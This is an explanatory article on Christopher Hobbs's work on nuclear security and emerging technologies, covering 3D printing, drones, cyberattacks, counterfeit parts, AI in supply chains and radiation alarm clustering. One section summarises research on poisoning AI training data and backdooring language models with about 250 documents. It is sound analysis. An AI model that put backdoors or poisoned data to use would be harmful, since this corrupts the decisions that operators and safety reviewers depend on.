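# Christopher Hobbs on emerging technologies and nuclear nonproliferation practice

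## Hobbs's field, and his part in research on 3D printing, drones and cyber tools

Christopher Hobbs is Professor of Science and International Security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. His research covers the protection of nuclear sites and materials, the spread of nuclear weapons, supply chains, and the use of public information for intelligence. He trained as a physicist and has a master's degree from Oxford and a doctorate from the University of London, according to his King's staff profile, *Professor Christopher Hobbs*. He has worked at King's since February 2006, according to the university's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security*. From 2014 to 2022 he led the UK's Nuclear Security Culture Programme, through which the British government paid for training, workshops and advice for nuclear organisations around the world. He is now a director of its successor,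 the Nuclear Security Capacity Building Programme, which brings together government, universities and industry to do similar work.

Nonproliferation means efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means to make them. Export controls and safeguards both serve this aim. Export controls are licensing rules on the sale or transfer of goods, software and knowledge that could help to make weapons. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Verification means checking, by measurement, inspection or other evidence, that a state keeps an arms control or disarmament commitment, such as a promise to dismantle warheads.

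Nuclear security usually deals with a different adversary, whether a thief, a terrorist or a disloyal employee. *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (Barrow, Bowen and colleagues, 2022), which Hobbs compiled with six others, uses the IAEA's definition of nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear or radioactive material and facilities. In the foreword, Laura Holgate, formerly of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organisation, notes that nuclear security, unlike safeguards, has no formal inspection regime and no global binding standards. A convention on physical protection binds the states that have joined it, but each state remains responsible for guarding its own sites.

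A small drone with a camera can affect each of these tasks differently. In nuclear security, guards can fly it along a power station's fence, and an intruder can fly the same model to study the guards. A nonproliferation analyst can search aerial pictures for an undeclared plant. A safeguards inspector might use the drone to count containers in a storage yard that the state has declared. In a disarmament inspection, the host might refuse to allow it on the site, because a camera near warheads could record secrets that no treaty obliges the host to share. An export licensing officer has to decide whether the drone, its engine or its software may leave the country.

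### What Hobbs has written and edited

A good deal of Hobbs's work involves new technology, mostly AI and data analysis. The selected publications on his King's College London profile include a 2018 article on algorithms and human analysts in open-source intelligence, a 2020 study of data science in radiation detection at borders, and a 2025 policy paper on AI and counterfeit parts. No title on the list concerns 3D printing or drones, and none is devoted to cyberattacks. But the list is incomplete. For example, it omits a 2017 article that Hobbs wrote with Robert Downes on nuclear terrorism and the usefulness of models for predicting it, which Barrow and colleagues cite. The list is therefore fair evidence that Hobbs's emphasis is on other subjects, but weaker evidence that he has never written about these.

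A search for King's research on 3D printing will turn up "3-D Printing: A Challenge to Nuclear Export Controls", a 2015 article in the *Strategic Trade Review* by Grant Christopher, who is a different person from Christopher Hobbs.

Two reference works come closest to filling the gap. The first is the Briefing Book, which the British government funded through the culture programme. Delegates to a 2022 conference in Vienna on the physical protection convention received printed copies, according to King's College London's *Latest edition of the Nuclear Security Briefing Book (NSBB) published* (2022). About a page covers emerging technologies, including drones, AI and cyberattacks but not 3D printing. The book treats these technologies as useful to both sides. For instance, operators might use AI to protect materials and information, and adversaries might use it against them. Seven people compiled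 the book, so no passage can be taken as Hobbs's view alone.

Hobbs also edited *The Oxford Handbook of Nuclear Security* (Oxford University Press, 2024) with Sarah Tzinieris of King's and Sukesh Aghara of the University of Massachusetts Lowell. It has 41 chapters by 63 authors, and King's College London's *King's academics publish the definitive book on nuclear security* (2023) presents it as the first major academic publication on the subject. The editors recruited industry practitioners as well as academics, and they looked beyond North America and Europe, including chapters on China, India, Nigeria, Russia and South Korea. Topics include the physics of nuclear materials, international law, national regulation, smuggling, forensics and emergency response.

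Hobbs co-wrote three of the chapters: the introduction with Tzinieris, one on British regulation with Tom Parkhouse, and one on the Covid-19 pandemic with Amelie Stoetzel. Other people wrote the two chapters on cyber threats. Including those chapters reflects a judgement by Hobbs and his co-editors that the subject matters, but the arguments are the chapter authors' own. No chapter title mentions drones, 3D printing or AI.

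### 3D printing and export controls

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. In *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*, a 2026 primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Grand-Clément and Reinertsen break the process into four steps. A designer makes a digital model of the object, software cuts the model into layers and sets the machine's instructions, the machine prints the object, and workers finish and inspect it. The primer deals with conventional arms, but the difficulty it describes for export controls also applies to nuclear ones.

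That difficulty arises because a part can be sent as a design file. Export controls developed around physical goods. A manufacturer applies for a licence and ships a crate, which a customs officer can open. If the manufacturer instead emails the design and the buyer prints the part, a controlled part has in effect crossed the border without any customs officer having the chance to see it. This could open a new "proliferation pathway", the field's term for a route by which a state or group could obtain the material, parts or knowledge for a weapon.

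The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civil and military uses, already treats technical data and technical assistance as technology that states may control. Sending a file without a licence can therefore be as unlawful as shipping the part. These controls are harder to enforce for files, and Grand-Clément and Reinertsen point out that a small print-on-demand business may not know that a customer's part has a military use, or that the location of a server can matter under export rules. They also mention a recent case in which authorities found that a 3D printing company had sent technical data to several countries without authorisation.

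The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that a leaked file would not much help a country that wanted nuclear weapons. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages: diffusion, in which new users gain access to it; adoption, in which they put it to work; integration, in which they fit it into an existing programme; and stabilization, in which other states respond and try to contain the effects. Digital files make diffusion easier but help much less with adoption and integration, because a file holds only what its designer could write down. Much of the skill in making demanding equipment is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and cannot fully put it into instructions.

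Montgomery tests the argument on the case of A.Q. Khan, usually considered the most harmful example of diffusion. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole plans for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the European consortium Urenco, and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two. Iran and Libya had the same problems. American and British intelligence were also able to trace the trade, following parts from the factory to a ship, which the authorities intercepted in 2003. Export controls grew tighter afterwards.

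North Korea fits the argument less well. It chose a better design and moved quickly to make the parts at home, and Montgomery accepts that this has contributed to the size of its stockpile. He replies that the first North Korean test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not bring it forward. That reply addresses only the date of the first weapon, so it does not show that the help was harmless.

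The Khan case is also a weak guide to 3D printing because a trail of physical parts exposed the network, and a printer might shorten that trail. Montgomery answers that buyers would still need suitable machines and feedstock, the raw material that a printer uses, and that orders for these can also serve as a warning. Files can expose a buyer too, if someone detects them. He also distinguishes making a component from making a bomb. Printing the nuclear core of a weapon was clearly out of reach when he wrote, and a printer only shapes material; it does not produce the enriched uranium or plutonium that a weapon needs. States that already have nuclear weapons stand to gain more from the technology than newcomers do. He bases the claim that 3D printing had not yet raised the risk of proliferation on a 2017 study from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which is old for a technology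 that keeps improving.

The 2026 evidence from conventional arms mostly supports him. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen interviewed 13 experts and found that armed forces use printers mainly for parts and components. Quality varies with the machine, the feedstock and the process, defects can be hard to detect, and skilled designers are scarce. A secret programme under sanctions is likely to face worse obstacles than well-funded armed forces working in the open. Export controls have also expanded since Montgomery wrote that the machines were not yet subject to them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the European Union's rules on dual-use goods now cover certain high-end printers and materials.

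The barrier of skill looks less secure. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen expect AI to help at every stage of 3D printing, from designing a part to catching its defects, and to take over some of the work that now requires experienced people. They also point to firearms. The files for the first working 3D-printed gun appeared online in 2013, and critics dismissed it as crude. Later designs became durable and lethal, though they still tend to be less reliable than factory-made guns. The comparison is limited because a gun can tolerate far larger flaws than a centrifuge can. The need for nuclear material will remain however good printers become, but any argument that relies on today's shortage of skill needs regular checking.

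### Drones

Small drones are among the few military products that a 3D printer can make almost whole, and they have become a danger to nuclear sites. In 2022 Barrow and colleagues called drones a salient threat to the nuclear industry because they were cheap, needed little skill and faced little meaningful regulation. An adversary might use one to watch a site, carry explosives or distract the guards during a conventional attack. They noted that opinions differed on whether commercial drones could seriously threaten a modern nuclear facility, though better batteries and heavier payloads were increasing the danger. The industry was also testing drones with cameras and sensors to watch its own perimeters.

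In 2026 that discussion turned from scenarios to actual drone strikes on nuclear plants. In May a drone strike at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates set fire to a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and unit 3 lost off-site power. An IAEA mission later judged the response effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). On 17 September a drone hit the cooling tower of a working reactor at Russia's Kursk plant. The reactor kept running and no fire broke out, according to The Straits Times' *Drone hit cooling tower on Thursday at Russian Kursk nuclear plant* (2026), and Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, reported "minor damage".

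On 9 November, a drone killed an electrician from Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on his way to work. Rosatom blamed Ukraine, but the IAEA did not name an attacker. Katola (2026) adds in *Drone kills Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant electrician on his way to work* that the IAEA's record then listed three deaths among plant staff since 29 October, one of them reported only by Russian officials.

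Events at Kursk give some support to those who doubted that a drone could do much damage to a reactor. Events at Barakah and Zaporizhzhia suggest that the doubters focused too narrowly on the reactor, because a plant also depends on equipment outside its best-protected buildings and on people who have to travel to work.

The incidents also fit poorly with the usual idea of nuclear security. Oxford University Press describes the *Handbook* as a study of efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear terrorism and other threats from non-state actors, but the incidents at Kursk and Zaporizhzhia took place in a war between states. A site's guards can prepare for an intruder with a shop-bought drone, but they cannot be expected to defend against a military air attack. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible when even the IAEA does not name the attacker.

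### Cyberattacks

The *Handbook* treats cyber threats more fully. Andrew Futter, a specialist in nuclear politics, wrote its chapter "Cyber Threats and Nuclear Vulnerabilities" with Jason Harris. Much of Futter's other work, including the book *Hacking the Bomb*, concerns the effect of new technology on nuclear weapons and deterrence (University of Leicester, *Professor Andrew Futter*), but this chapter is about the security of the nuclear sector. According to King's College London's summary, Futter and Harris argue that cyber threats are likely to grow, given recent trends and the sector's move to digital systems. A later chapter by Christopher Spirito and Aghara covers the defence of nuclear facilities.

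Operators install digital systems for their benefits, and Barrow and colleagues credit these systems with making control, monitoring and security more efficient, accurate and reliable. The systems also give attackers more targets, including the controls that run a plant, the equipment that protects it and the records that account for its material. An attacker might disrupt these for the sake of disruption or to prepare for a physical assault.

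The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked the control systems of Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Barrow and colleagues cite it as proof that a cyberattack can sabotage nuclear equipment, while Montgomery lists it among the countermeasures that limited the value of Khan's technology to Iran. Stuxnet was both a nonproliferation tool and a breach of nuclear security, because it attacked a nuclear facility with a method that others could study.

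*Cybersecurity of the civil nuclear sector*, a 2024 paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, lists more ordinary weaknesses in civil plants. Some plants run old or custom-built software. The industry has a strong tradition of safety but has given too little attention to digital risks. People trained to prevent accidents think about equipment that fails by chance, which is a different problem from an intruder making it fail on purpose. More countries are also considering nuclear power, and many of the new plants will be more digitally connected than older ones.

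AI adds to the pressure on them. Chatham House warned that AI could make hacking tools cheaper and easier to use, so that more people could carry out attacks. Defenders can use AI too, but a plant that runs old software may be slower to benefit than an attacker who can start with the newest tools.

Barrow and colleagues emphasise the risk from the "unwitting insider", an employee who lets an attacker in through carelessness rather than malice. They consider training and a strong security culture no less important than advanced technical defences. They also worry about outside suppliers, whose cyber security may be weaker than the plant's own. Much of Hobbs's own research in recent years has dealt with other risks that can reach a nuclear plant through its supply chain.

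## Case studies and a survey of counterfeit nuclear parts, and what AI may change

In 2006, counterfeit steel pipes carrying steam at a nuclear power plant in China burst and killed two workers. In *Counterfeiting, Artificial Intelligence, and Supply Chains in the Nuclear Sector*, Hobbs and Naser (2025) use the accident to show how a false certificate can hide a defect. Steel used at high temperatures needs heat treatment to resist cracking. A seller who skips the treatment and forges the paperwork can deliver a pipe that looks the same as a sound one.

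Zoha Naser is a research assistant at King's. She and Hobbs wrote the paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organisation. It draws on an earlier handbook of cases, *Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Hobbs, Naser and colleagues, 2024). Both works use the IAEA's collective term, "counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items" (CFSI). A counterfeit item imitates an original without legal authorisation. A fraudulent item is one that its seller misrepresents, often with a false certificate. A suspect item is one that someone has reason to doubt but has not yet checked. The industry calls a part "non-conforming" if it misses its specification through an honest mistake.

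The IAEA paid for the work on the handbook as part of a research project that ran from 2023 to 2024 and brought together experts from 11 countries. Hobbs and colleagues searched public databases, government archives, news reports and court records. They accept that this leaves gaps, because nuclear organisations disclose little. Confidentiality, fear of lawsuits and national security rules discourage countries from sharing what they know about counterfeits, according to the IAEA's *Tackling Counterfeit Items in the Nuclear Supply Chain*. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent frauds that grew too large to hide and countries whose regulators publish their findings.

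### How counterfeits got in

South Korea's certificate scandal began in April 2012, when the operator Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power received an anonymous tip. Investigators found that eight suppliers had sold the company 7,682 items with false quality certificates since 2003. Most were ordinary commercial parts such as fuses and relays, and the authorities maintained that they could not have caused an accident. In May 2013 the regulator also found false certificates for control cables at six reactors. Those cables operate pumps and safety valves, so a plant would depend on them in an emergency.

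The manufacturer, JS Cable, had won a contract for cable that it reportedly could not make to the required standard. A Canadian company tested six samples, and only one passed. Managers at the operator then allegedly helped JS Cable, its testing firm and engineers at the national electricity company to falsify the reports so that every sample appeared to pass, even though some of these people should have rejected the cable. JS Cable earned about $18 million from the cable. Prosecutors indicted 100 people on corruption charges.

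In a Canadian case, the buyer was honest and the deception happened further up the supply chain. In 2007 a plant bought 50 operational amplifiers, small components that strengthen weak electrical signals. Its supplier had bought them from a vendor, which had bought them from an unauthorised distributor. The purchasing department missed the counterfeits, and five went into service. One was in a system that shuts down the reactor. Staff caught the counterfeits when it failed a safety test they ran every three weeks, tripping at 121.8% instead of 119.5%.

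Haste seems to have been the problem at Laguna Verde in Mexico, where a contractor made an urgent repair to an emergency diesel generator in 2012. The generator caught fire soon afterwards. One type of bearing inside it had the right part number but a slightly different design, and its silver coating had worn away and blocked the lubrication. Investigators could not establish where the faulty coating had entered the supply chain, and they struggled to decide whether the part was counterfeit or merely non-conforming.

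Close scrutiny does not always stop fraud either. At France's Creusot Forge, which makes heavy reactor components, the owner Areva found inconsistencies in the manufacturing records of about 400 parts dating back to 1965. Inspectors from five other countries who visited in late 2016 reported an alleged falsification from that September, when the forge was already under investigation. On-site inspectors from Areva and the electricity company EDF had missed it.

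These are mostly safety cases, and the sellers appear to have wanted money rather than sabotage. Hobbs and colleagues connect them to nuclear security by asking what an attacker could do with the same weakness. A failed backup generator would make an attack on a plant more damaging, and a fake chip could give an intruder a way into the computers that control its alarms. The IAEA gave a similar reason for starting its project, warning that counterfeit components can undermine the equipment that protects a site. The reasoning is sound but hypothetical. Hobbs and Naser have to look outside the nuclear industry for a supply chain that someone did turn into a weapon, and they cite the pagers and walkie-talkies that exploded in Lebanon in September 2024 and killed more than 30 people.

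### How common the problem is

In 1990 the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that at least 72 of the country's 113 operating nuclear plants (64%) had, or were suspected of having, counterfeit or non-conforming parts. Hobbs and Naser cite this 36-year-old figure as evidence that counterfeiting may be widespread. But it includes unintentional defects and unconfirmed suspicions, so the share of plants with proven counterfeits must have been lower.

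In a later American case, the number of plants affected by counterfeits was three, one or none, depending on the definition. After three companies recalled about 144,000 counterfeit circuit breakers in 2006 and 2007, the US nuclear regulator searched purchasing records and found three plants that had bought breakers of that brand during the period. Two proved that theirs were genuine. The third, Catawba, could not confirm the origin of four breakers and removed them from its stock.

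The most recent figure comes from Hobbs and Naser's own survey, which they date to September 2024. More than 40% of respondents from the nuclear industry reported that their organisations had experienced attempts to bring in counterfeits. Hobbs and Naser do not give the number of respondents, how they recruited them or the wording of the question. King's researchers ran an anonymous survey of nuclear professionals for the IAEA project, with a closing date of 30 April, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA project considers implications of counterfeit and fraudulent items*. It is unclear whether this is the same survey.

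A survey like this can establish that many people in the industry have encountered the problem, but not what share of plants contain counterfeit parts. People who have dealt with a counterfeit are more likely to respond to a survey about it, and several colleagues may report the same incident. The question also covers only attempts that somebody noticed. Organisations with better inspectors will notice and report more of these, so a high figure could partly reflect good detection.

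The industry's assessment was less alarming. The World Nuclear Association's *Countering counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items in the nuclear supply chain* (2019) described the extent of infiltration as relatively small, though it called the number of cases concerning. This is compatible with the survey, since most attempts may fail. Regulators have become more worried since then. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Workshop on Counterfeit, Fraudulent and Suspect Items (CFSI) Management* mentions that many countries have had recent cases of falsified certificates and of counterfeit equipment being delivered. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2022 American investigation that counted more than 100 instances at US plants in one financial year, while reporting was declining.

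### Risks from a plant's own AI tools

Large companies already use AI to forecast shortages, track stock and assess suppliers. Hobbs and Naser found that the nuclear industry had made only limited use of such tools, so most of the risks they describe have yet to arise there. They presented a draft of the paper to 23 experts in Vienna in January 2025, at a meeting described in VCDNP's *Workshop on the Nexus of Nuclear Security, Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

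Their first concern is data poisoning. A model that rates suppliers learns from past records which features tend to accompany problems. Someone who slips false records into that training data can make the model rate a counterfeiter as reliable, and the plant may then order from it. Hobbs and Naser cite a 2019 New York University study in which researchers tampered with training images so that driving software mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A few bad records are hard to find in a huge dataset, and an insider who knows the model is well placed to choose false records that would be effective.

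Hobbs and Naser write that an attacker can significantly alter a model's decisions by poisoning as little as 0.1% of its training data. They attribute the figure to "studies", but they cite *AI and the software supply chain* (Chickowski, 2023), a blog post that a freelance writer wrote for a company that sells software security.

Better evidence appeared six months after their paper, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The training sets contained 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The researchers added documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model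 misbehave whenever it appears. They found that 250 documents were enough, whatever the model's size. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, these made up 0.00016% of the data. That is about one six-hundredth of the share Hobbs and Naser cite.

The result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. If an attacker needs a roughly fixed number, adding more clean data does not make poisoning harder. This makes poisoning a more serious worry, but the study does not show how easily someone could corrupt a purchasing tool. Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple and says they triggered low-stakes behaviour. A model that rates suppliers from customs records also differs from a general language model, and an attacker would first have to get false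 records into its data.

Employees may also give secrets away to chatbots. In April 2023 staff at Samsung put source code and internal meeting documents into ChatGPT. In a nuclear organisation the equivalent might be the route of a shipment, or a list of obsolete parts that the plant is struggling to replace. The list would be valuable to a counterfeiter because it shows what the plant might buy in a hurry from an unfamiliar supplier. Hobbs and Naser write that chatbot companies store such material and train on it, and that a later user might then extract it. Whether this can happen depends on the provider's terms, so a plant has reason to read the contract before its staff use the tool.

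Hobbs and Naser also worry about opacity. A deep learning model can produce a safe rating for a supplier without a usable explanation, whereas a nuclear operator has to support its safety and security judgements with clear arguments and evidence. They do not think this rules out AI, but they want people to decide how much human judgement each use requires. They also describe AI as constantly learning, which would make approval harder because the system would soon differ from the one the operator tested. This description does not apply to many models, which stay fixed until their developers update them, so an operator can test and approve a particular version.

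People may also come to trust the software too much. Looking closely at a part is one of the oldest ways to detect a counterfeit, and if cameras and software take over the job, inspectors will get less practice. The plant could then lose its independent way to catch the software's errors. Hobbs and Naser offer this as a possibility and cite no measurements of inspectors losing their skill.

Finally, the AI system can itself contain counterfeits. A single model may rely on hundreds of software libraries and modules, most written by outsiders. In 2023 the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking ring, placed fraudulent packages on public code repositories and stole cryptocurrency from people who downloaded them. Attackers did something similar in 2024 with fake tools for Python, the main programming language for AI. When Hobbs and Naser wrote, they knew of no such attack on an AI system, but they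 reasoned that AI shares the weaknesses of the software it relies on. They also cite an estimate that 37% of the world's software was unlicensed, but this is weak support because unlicensed software is not necessarily malicious.

### Invented companies and forged certificates

Counterfeiters can also use AI to create portraits and career histories for a sham company's invented employees, and to write test reports and quality certificates for its parts. In 2022, journalists at Insider identified several companies that used AI-generated pictures of invented staff to look legitimate. One of them had a contract with the police department in Austin, Texas.

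The nearest example from a critical industry is AOG Technics, a British company that sold fraudulent jet engine parts, some of which reached major airlines. After the company was exposed in 2023, Bloomberg reported that the LinkedIn profiles of several executives, including the head of quality assurance, were fake. Hobbs and Naser acknowledge that the case does not appear to have involved AI. They also cite document frauds in the nuclear industry that did not involve AI, in South Korea, at Creusot and at Britain's Sellafield site, where staff falsified data on fuel pellets. Their evidence that AI can produce convincing technical documents is FORGE, a security system that fills a company's servers with fake files so that a thief cannot tell which are real.

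The threat is therefore inferred by analogy. Forgers have deceived nuclear plants before, and AI can produce good forgeries, so forgers with AI could deceive plants again. The VCDNP obscured this when it published the paper, because its *Expert Papers* (2025) describes the case studies as "all enhanced with the help of AI", which contradicts what Hobbs and Naser wrote. Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) are more careful in a companion report, *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, where they list better counterfeit certificates among the things that AI could help a criminal make.

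AI can now write a believable certificate, but how much this would help a counterfeiter is unclear. Manufacturers and suppliers in South Korea falsified more than 2,000 test certificates without AI. They were real companies with real customers, and in the cable case the customer's own managers allegedly took part, so a more polished forgery would have helped them little. AI should be more useful to an outsider like AOG Technics, which has to invent a reputation, or to someone who wants to approach many plants at once with different paperwork. A buyer's best defence against either is to ask the laboratory named on the certificate whether it issued the document, since this works however good the forgery looks.

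### Using AI to find counterfeits

Hobbs and Naser give AI's defensive uses almost as much weight as its risks. Few companies know who supplies their suppliers. In a 2021 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, only 2% could map their supply chain beyond the second tier. The American company Altana builds such maps from customs declarations, shipping data and order descriptions. In the Canadian case, the amplifiers came from an unauthorised distributor two steps up the supply chain from the plant's supplier, and a good map might have revealed that link.

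Other tools screen individual suppliers. Exiger, another American company, rates them for financial, criminal, cyber, ownership and other risks, and its customers include the US nuclear sector. Case Lackner and Zarka add that AI could help to detect deepfakes and false credentials, which would help to expose a company with invented staff.

Visual inspection examines the part itself. The Israeli company Cybord photographs electronic components during assembly and compares the images and spectroscopic data with records of genuine and counterfeit parts. Its software also checks the manufacturer's markings and looks for cracks and corrosion. A similar system for mechanical parts might have detected the odd bearing at Laguna Verde. It would have been less help with the South Korean cables, whose faults appeared only when a laboratory tested them under accident conditions. Hobbs and Naser also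 suggest that cameras which now check whether workers are wearing protective equipment could be trained for the much harder task of spotting behaviour that suggests someone is inserting a counterfeit.

The evidence for these products is thin. Hobbs and Naser describe them largely from the companies' own websites and publicity, and give no figures for how many counterfeits the tools catch or how many genuine parts they wrongly reject. A plant would need both figures before relying on such a tool.

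### A buyer in the loop or on the loop

Hobbs and Naser's main safeguard is to keep a human "in the loop", taking part in the system's decisions, rather than "on the loop", only supervising. They prefer this for nuclear purchasing at least while the industry gains experience with AI, and they expect that some decisions about suppliers will always need human review.

In a hypothetical case, a plant needs a relay that its original manufacturer no longer makes. A model gives each possible supplier a risk score from 0 to 100. One supplier is a sham company with forged certificates, but it scores only 12 because its owners have poisoned the model's training data.

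With a buyer in the loop, the plant cannot place the order until the buyer approves it. The buyer finds the testing laboratory's telephone number independently, calls, learns that the laboratory has never heard of the supplier, and rejects the order. With a buyer on the loop, the software orders automatically from any supplier that scores below 20. The buyer monitors a list of orders and can cancel any of them, but a score of 12 gives the buyer no reason to check this one, so the relay arrives at the plant.

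The buyer in the loop caught the relay by checking something other than the score. A buyer who approved every part with a low score would formally be in the loop but would have let the same relay through. Hobbs and Naser warn that people who trust a system too much become complacent and less able to spot its errors.

Checking also takes time. If the plant places 1,000 orders a month and each check takes half an hour, the checks will take 500 hours, or about three people's full-time work. Hobbs and Naser accept that too much human involvement would cancel the benefits of the software. They suggest that people focus on critical parts, the choice of suppliers, and test and certification data. For example, a plant could let software reorder office supplies but still require a telephone call for every safety relay.

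Even that arrangement works only if the buyer is honest. In South Korea, some of the people who reviewed the cable's test results allegedly helped to falsify the reports. A plant can make such collusion harder by having someone outside the purchasing department confirm the results directly with the laboratory.

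## Experiments and expert studies of detection, open-source analysis and verification

Hobbs has studied three kinds of decision in which people have to combine technical evidence with their own judgement. Customs officers at a port have a few minutes to decide whether to stop a shipment that a machine has flagged. Intelligence analysts make judgements from public sources, and inspectors check that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead.

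### Radiation alarms at ports

Many ports scan containers with radiation portal monitors, fixed detectors that measure gamma rays and neutrons as a truck drives slowly past. Neutrons always set off an alarm, but few cargoes emit them. Gamma rays are much more common, so they set off an alarm only when the total gamma count exceeds a threshold. Ordinary goods often exceed it. For example, a container full of ceramics, fertilizer or granite, which contain natural radioactive material, can cause a "nuisance alarm", one with a harmless source.

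The first radiation scan of a container takes less than a minute, but following up an alarm with handheld instruments may take tens of minutes, and unpacking the container can take several hours. Hobbs, McBurney and Oliver (2020), in *Data Science in Support of Radiation Detection for Border Monitoring*, cite a US Department of Energy estimate that natural materials set off alarms for 1.66% of containers at seaports. They calculate that at this rate Shanghai, the world's busiest port, would have about 1,800 nuisance alarms a day. This calculation treats every twenty-foot unit of cargo as one container, but a forty-foot container counts as two units, so the true number would be lower, though still large.

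A port can reduce the number of alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but this makes it less likely to detect a real threat. If the threshold is 100 and a typical shipment of fertilizer measures 120, raising the threshold to 130 stops the fertilizer alarms but also lets through a dangerous source that measures 115.

Ports deal with this trade-off very differently. Earlier research by Hobbs, Robert Downes and Daniel Salisbury, based on surveys and interviews with front-line officials, found that nuisance alarm rates ranged from less than 1% at some facilities to more than 10% at others. Officers followed up over 90% of alarms with a second inspection at some facilities and fewer than 1% at others. A more sensitive detector would achieve little where officers follow up almost no alarms. According to King's College London's summary, the research found a fragmented system in which safety and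 commercial concerns often overshadow security.

### Comparing cargoes that pass at different speeds

Hobbs, Peter McBurney and Dominic Oliver wanted to identify harmless cargo during the first scan, using data that radiation monitors already collect. Other researchers had tried new hardware, and governments invested tens of millions of dollars in monitors that can identify a radioactive substance as well as detect it, but these monitors struggled to meet requirements at ports.

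A standard monitor takes a gamma reading every 0.2 seconds. The readings form a profile, a curve showing how radiation varies along the container. Two loads of fertilizer should produce similar curves, but trucks in the study took from 5.2 to 33.8 seconds to pass, and a slower truck produces a longer curve. A program that compared two profiles reading by reading would often be comparing different parts of the two containers.

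Dynamic time warping solves this by lining up the profiles before comparing them. Speech recognition uses the same technique because people say the same word at different speeds. One reading in the first profile may match several in the second, as long as the matching covers both profiles from start to finish and never goes backwards. The method uses the allowed matching with the smallest total difference.

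The usual way to find it is to fill in a table. Call the readings of the first profile x and those of the second y. D(i,j) is the smallest total difference between the first i readings of x and the first j readings of y:

D(i,j) = |x_i − y_j| + min[D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1), D(i−1,j−1)]

The first term is the difference between the two current readings. The second is the smallest running total among the cells one step back along x, y, or both. The table starts with D(1,1) = |x_1 − y_1|, and the calculation ignores any cell outside the table.

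In an invented example, the same cargo passes a monitor twice. The faster pass gives the profile 1, 3, 1 and the slower pass gives 1, 1, 3, 1.

| | y = 1 | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 1** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **x = 3** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **x = 1** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, 0. The method matches the single opening 1 with both opening 1s of the slower pass, then matches the two peaks and the two ends. Comparing the first three readings in order would have given 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, with one reading left over.

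Differences in strength affect the distance, but differences in speed do not. A cargo with the profile 1, 2, 1 is at a distance of 1 from the slower pass, because its peak of 2 is matched with a 3. Hobbs and colleagues also divide the total by the number of matched pairs, so that long profiles do not look more different just because they contain more readings. Dividing by the four pairs in this example gives 0.25.

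### What the port data showed

The IAEA supplied records of more than 1,000 alarms from road monitors at ports in three countries. The researchers discarded alarms with a missing customs code, an unreliable weight or obviously faulty readings, such as a long tail that probably came from trucks stuck in a queue. That left 720. They subtracted the background radiation from each profile and divided the result by the shipment's weight. Because weather and detector position also affect the readings, they compared only alarms from the same lane. The busiest lane had 153 alarms.

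One small trial compared five shipments, three of fertilizer, one of ceramics and one of clay. The fertilizer profiles were 0.32, 0.53 and 0.55 apart from each other, and 1.23 to 1.50 from those of the other two goods. Ceramics and clay were 0.93 apart. The method grouped the fertilizer shipments together even though one of their trucks had driven faster than the others.

For the larger test, the researchers used agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with each alarm as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one is left. The method doesn't require an advance estimate of the number of kinds of cargo, which a port would not know. The researchers tried three ways of measuring the distance between groups: by their closest members, by their most distant members and by the average over all pairs. Each time, alarms from glazed ceramics, bathroom ceramics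 and fertilizer, the three most common goods in the lane, tended to end up near other alarms from the same kind of goods.

A port could use this to check cargo declarations. If a container declared as bathroom ceramics had a profile typical of fertilizer, officers would inspect it. If the profile matched the declaration, an officer would judge whether the match was strong enough to release the container. Clearing containers this way would free time for alarms that are harder to explain, and perhaps let the port lower its alarm threshold.

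Hobbs and colleagues call the study exploratory because they had too little data to measure how much time the method would save. They want to repeat it with thousands of alarms, which would also let them measure how well each record fits its group. They judged the grouping from diagrams with a coloured dot for each type of cargo. Even with 153 alarms, they could have calculated an overall score for the agreement between groups and customs codes, which would have shown how much better than chance the method did.

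The customs codes are also a weakness. They are based on the shipper's declaration, so a false one would mislabel a profile. The researchers therefore recommend building a reference database from cargo that inspectors have confirmed. More importantly, every alarm in the dataset had a natural, harmless cause. The study is evidence that the method can tell fertilizer from ceramics, but Hobbs and colleagues did not test whether it would pick out a threat and leave that to future research.

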